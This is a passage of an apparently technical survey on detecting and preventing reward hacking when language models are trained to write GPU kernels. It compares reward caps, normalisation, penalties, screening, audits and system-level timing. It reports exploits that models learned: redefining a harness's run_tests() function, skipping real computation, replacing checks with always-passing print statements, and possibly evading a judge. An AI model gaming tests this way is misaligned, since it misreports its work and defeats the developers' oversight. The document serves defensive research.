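| GPU | Mean speedup | Mean without the fastest program | Median | 75th percentile | Maximum |
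|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.12 | 2.65 | 1.42 | 2.25 | 120 |
| H100 | 3.85 | 2.39 | 1.32 | 1.76 | 368 |

The mean on the A100 is higher than the 75th percentile, so at least three quarters of the tasks gained less than the average. One program accounts for 15% of the total. The mean is higher on the H100 than on the A100, but the median is lower, and removing one program from each list makes the A100 mean the higher of the two.

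Dai and colleagues report the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ speedups and takes the $n$th root. Changing one speedup among 250 programs from 1 to 120 raises the geometric mean by only 2%, while the ordinary mean rises from 2.64 to 3.12. The geometric mean limits the effect of a rare extreme speedup, but a common exploit can still inflate it. If a third of the programs had a false speedup of 49 instead of a true speedup of 1, it would more than triple.

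A common exploit can inflate the median too. If 82 false scores ranked above 168 honest programs whose speedups were distributed like those of the finished CUDA-L1, the median speedup would be about 2.2 instead of 1.42. Developers therefore need to remove the cheats before calculating any average, then report the median and quartiles along with the mean.

### Studies that isolate one change

No kernel study from 2025 or 2026 appears to change only the clipping or normalisation and then count exploits. Dai and colleagues compared stepped rewards with raw speedup, but measured correctness and speed. Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation in AMDKernelVault and reported more stable training.

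Liu, Xu and colleagues came closer in *Dr. Kernel* by keeping the speedup cap at 3 and switching off only their check for exploits. The check records which Triton kernels run and treats a program as incorrect if none does. One program the model wrote skipped the real computation in PyTorch's default training mode, which inflated its measured speedup. Without the check, progress stopped after about 50 steps. This comparison covers the two arms with a bounded reward and suggests that checks are still needed with a cap at 3. It doesn't show what the cap contributed, because neither run used the raw speedup.

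*Audit Where Hacks Pay* gives the nearest analysis of normalisation, using two tasks with pass/fail rewards. An easy-to-run test supplies the reward, and a stricter test audits some of the answers that pass. One method audits passing answers at random and increases the penalty for each cheat it catches to make up for the answers it doesn't check. On average, this gives the same advantages as auditing every passing answer if GRPO only subtracts the group's mean, but not if it also divides by the standard deviation.

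The difference arises because the division limits how far an advantage can be from zero in either direction. However large the penalty, a single caught cheat in a group of eight can't have an advantage below −2.47, while every other answer's advantage approaches +0.35 as the penalty grows. With a large penalty, the update therefore reinforces cheats that the audit missed about as much as correct answers. In a calculated example with four cheats and four failures, the method cancelled nearly all of the average push towards cheating but didn't reverse it. A full audit would have reversed it. Normalisation can therefore weaken a penalty, but this calculation covers only single updates. It doesn't compare cheating rates after training or address large speed scores.

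*GARDO* (2025) did compare training with and without the division, in reinforcement learning for image generators. Leaving out the division reduced reward hacking, as judged by quality scores that training didn't use, but didn't solve the problem on its own. The training reward stayed largely as high as it was with the division.

### Penalties, screening and imperfect detectors

There is more evidence for remedies that identify the cheats. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark that grew out of a project in the MATS research training programme, compares several interventions against reward hacking on one deliberately faulty task. In this task, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, writes Python solutions to medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 200 steps on 992 problems, with 16 answers per problem, and ran three seeds for each intervention.

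The harness tests an answer by calling run_tests(), but the fault lets an answer replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The prompt includes the name but doesn't say that the function can be replaced. An answer counts as cheating if it passes its own tests and fails the real ones. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of answers. In every run without an intervention, it found the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps, and afterwards it cheated in about 79% of answers to new problems. Another 14% were correct but still replaced the tests. Models trained without the fault cheated about 0% of the time.

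The reward in this experiment was 3 for passing the tests plus 0.5 for the right format, so it was already bounded. A cap on large scores would have changed nothing, because cheating solutions received the same reward as correct ones.

The researchers tried two ways of using a detector. A penalty subtracts 3 from the reward of a flagged answer, which leaves only the 0.5 given for format. Screening removes the flagged answer from the update. With a perfect detector, the cheating rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the fault, which surprised the researchers, and they didn't explain it.

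Screening may have let some cheating through because it only leaves cheating answers out of the training data, whereas a penalty discourages them. Correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the screened data, and the model came to replace tests more often.

Real detectors make mistakes, so the researchers also flipped some of the perfect detector's labels at random to lower its accuracy to 90% or 70%. They added a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

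| Detector | Accuracy in training | Result with penalties | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe | About 80% with penalties | 0% cheating | One of three runs learned to cheat |
| Judge | About 50% | Offered protection, but the model learned less | Two of three runs learned to cheat, and the model learned less |

The random errors at 90% accuracy did more harm than the probe's errors at 80%. With penalties, one of the three runs learned to cheat, and average cheating was 15%. Overall accuracy can mislead, as the judge's results show. The judge caught 85–95% of the cheats, which helped limit cheating, but it also flagged many answers without cheats, which hurt learning.

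The run that failed at 90% accuracy shows how a penalty can be too small. Nine out of ten cheats earned 0.5, and the tenth earned 3.5:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An ordinary wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5, so cheating still earned more than failing. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.10, though it would also have penalised wrongly flagged answers more heavily. In general, if cheating adds $B$ to the reward and the detector catches a share $q$ of the cheats, the penalty has to exceed $B/q$ to outweigh the gain on average.

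Cheating rose above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs (five detectors with three seeds each), a difference that could easily be chance. Screening harmed learning slightly less, by 2.3 percentage points at equal accuracy. Most runs either stopped the cheating completely or ended with 40–60% of it, so a study with one seed could have reached almost any conclusion.

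Models may also learn to avoid detection. In runs that ended in cheating, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 points over the run. In one such run, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was worse at long answers. It ended up flagging nearly every answer, so the few cheats it missed made up most of the small batch that remained. There were too few such runs to establish that the model had learned to evade the judge.

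The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which asks for or permits cheating during training and drops that instruction afterwards. The model is meant to link cheating with the instruction and not cheat without it. Protection was partial and varied greatly between runs. The prompt that protected best, which also described the exploit, reduced coding performance the most.

### What each remedy needs to know

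| Remedy | What the developer must know | Effect on a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cap or logarithm | The plausible range of honest speedups | Earns less, but never less than a slower honest program |
| Penalty | Which programs cheat | Earns less than a failure if the detector catches enough cheats |
| Screening | Which programs cheat | Has no direct effect on the update |
| Inoculation prompt | A suitable instruction, sometimes with a description of the exploit | Still earns its reward in training |
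| Repaired harness | How the exploit works | Gets its true score or fails |

Shaping needs the least information, so it can limit the effect of an exploit that nobody has discovered yet. For the same reason, it can't distinguish that exploit from a real gain. Penalties can distinguish the two, but only as accurately as the detector does.

A reward cap and a penalty work well together because the cap limits how large the penalty has to be. Suppose a detector catches 60% of cheats, roughly what Li and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1. If a cheat earns a reward of 18 and a failed program earns 0, the penalty must exceed 30 to make cheating worse than failing on average. If rewards are capped at 3, the penalty only has to exceed 5. A smaller penalty also does less damage when the detector flags a legitimate program by mistake.

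A good detector may take too much compute to run on every program, so *Audit Where Hacks Pay* first checks the groups with the fewest passing answers, because a cheating answer gets the largest advantage when few others in its group pass. On LeetCode problems, this reduced cheating to near zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left cheating at 36–52% late in training and used about twice as many checks.

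The size of the penalty was just as important. Passing earns a reward of $a$ and failing earns $b$. If every passing answer in a group is a cheat, giving the caught cheats $b$ makes all the group's rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. Giving the cheats $2b-a$ instead reverses the advantages, so the update pushes the model away from them as strongly as it would have pushed towards them if they had earned $a$.

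### Timing kernels inside a serving system

The second harness should measure speed differently from the first, because two harnesses with similar code may share a fault. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests each kernel inside the software that would use it. Its 31 tasks come from code changes that developers had accepted into PyTorch and two systems for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. After unit tests, the generated kernel replaces the original, and a separate program sends requests to the whole system and measures the time to the first token and the average time for each later token. Another test checks whether the language model still answers as accurately with the new kernel.

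This timer runs until the answer arrives, so it includes work on a hidden stream. If the system doesn't wait for that work, the answer will probably be wrong. A cached output soon fails because later computations use it thousands of times with changing data. The timer and the accuracy test run in separate processes, so a kernel can't overwrite them. Huang and colleagues base these claims on the system's design and don't report how many exploits it caught.

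The full system also exposes errors that unit tests miss. One generated kernel added partial sums in a varying order and rounded them differently from the original. The kernel passed its unit tests and the differences were tiny, but they built up over many layers and thousands of tokens and lowered the language model's score on mathematics problems. Across five models, the generated code passed all unit tests on 43% of tasks, but only 19% of attempts also preserved accuracy and speed.

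Timing the whole system makes small gains hard to see. If a kernel takes a fraction $f$ of the running time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole system speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

A real 10% speedup of a kernel that takes 5% of a system's running time makes the system about 0.5% faster, which is less than the variation of about 1% between repeated runs. A false claim of an 18-fold speedup is much easier to detect. If the kernel takes 20% of the running time, a real 18-fold speedup would make the system 1.23 times as fast, so no change in the system's speed would show that the claim is false.

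The benchmark also has only 31 tasks, which is too few to compare cheating rates. A fall from 32.8% to 20% would be 1.2 standard errors. The benchmark is better suited to checking the fastest programs from each arm than to replacing the larger test on unseen tasks.

### Warning signs during training

Before the final test, developers can watch for several patterns that suggest where to look for cheating, though none of them proves it.

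| Sign | Likely cause | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Speedups leap on many tasks at once | An exploit of the shared harness | The fastest programs from several tasks |
| Speedup leaps on one task | A better algorithm, a fault in that task or a timing disturbance | The amount of computation required, then a second timing |
| The mean rises but the median doesn't | A few programs with very large scores | The programs with the highest raw scores |
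| Programs for unrelated tasks become nearly identical | A reusable exploit, or copying from examples in the prompt | The code they share beyond the usual setup |
| More programs beat the reference slightly, but few by 20% | Kernels that replace only a trivial operation | The share of running time in the generated kernels |
| Correct programs suddenly appear on very hard tasks | Copies of the reference or a weak correctness test | Which operations the programs run |
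| The detector flags fewer programs as outputs grow longer | Evasion of the detector | A random sample, read by a person |

A rare exploit can raise the mean speedup while hardly changing the median. If legitimate programs average a speedup of 1.25 and 5% of programs have a false speedup of 18, the mean rises to 2.09 and the median hardly moves. With rewards capped at 3, the mean reward would be only 1.34. Because a cap can hide this sign of an exploit, developers should record the raw speedups even if training never uses them.

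Copies and trivial kernels don't cause a leap in speedup, because their speedups are close to 1. Baronio and colleagues blame the copies on tasks too hard for the model, so a run that starts producing them may need easier tasks or a stronger model as well as a stricter check. In an early *Dr. Kernel* run, the share of programs at least as fast as the reference kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stopped improving after about 100 steps. Lazy optimization caused this, and the profiling term in the reward later helped to reduce it.

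A fall in cheating during training may not last. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that first tried to rewrite their tests, failed to earn reward that way and turned to honest solutions. When those earned too little, the models went back to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. Cheating then dominated the rest of training. A measurement taken only during the honest phase would have missed this, so the independent checker should sample programs throughout the run.
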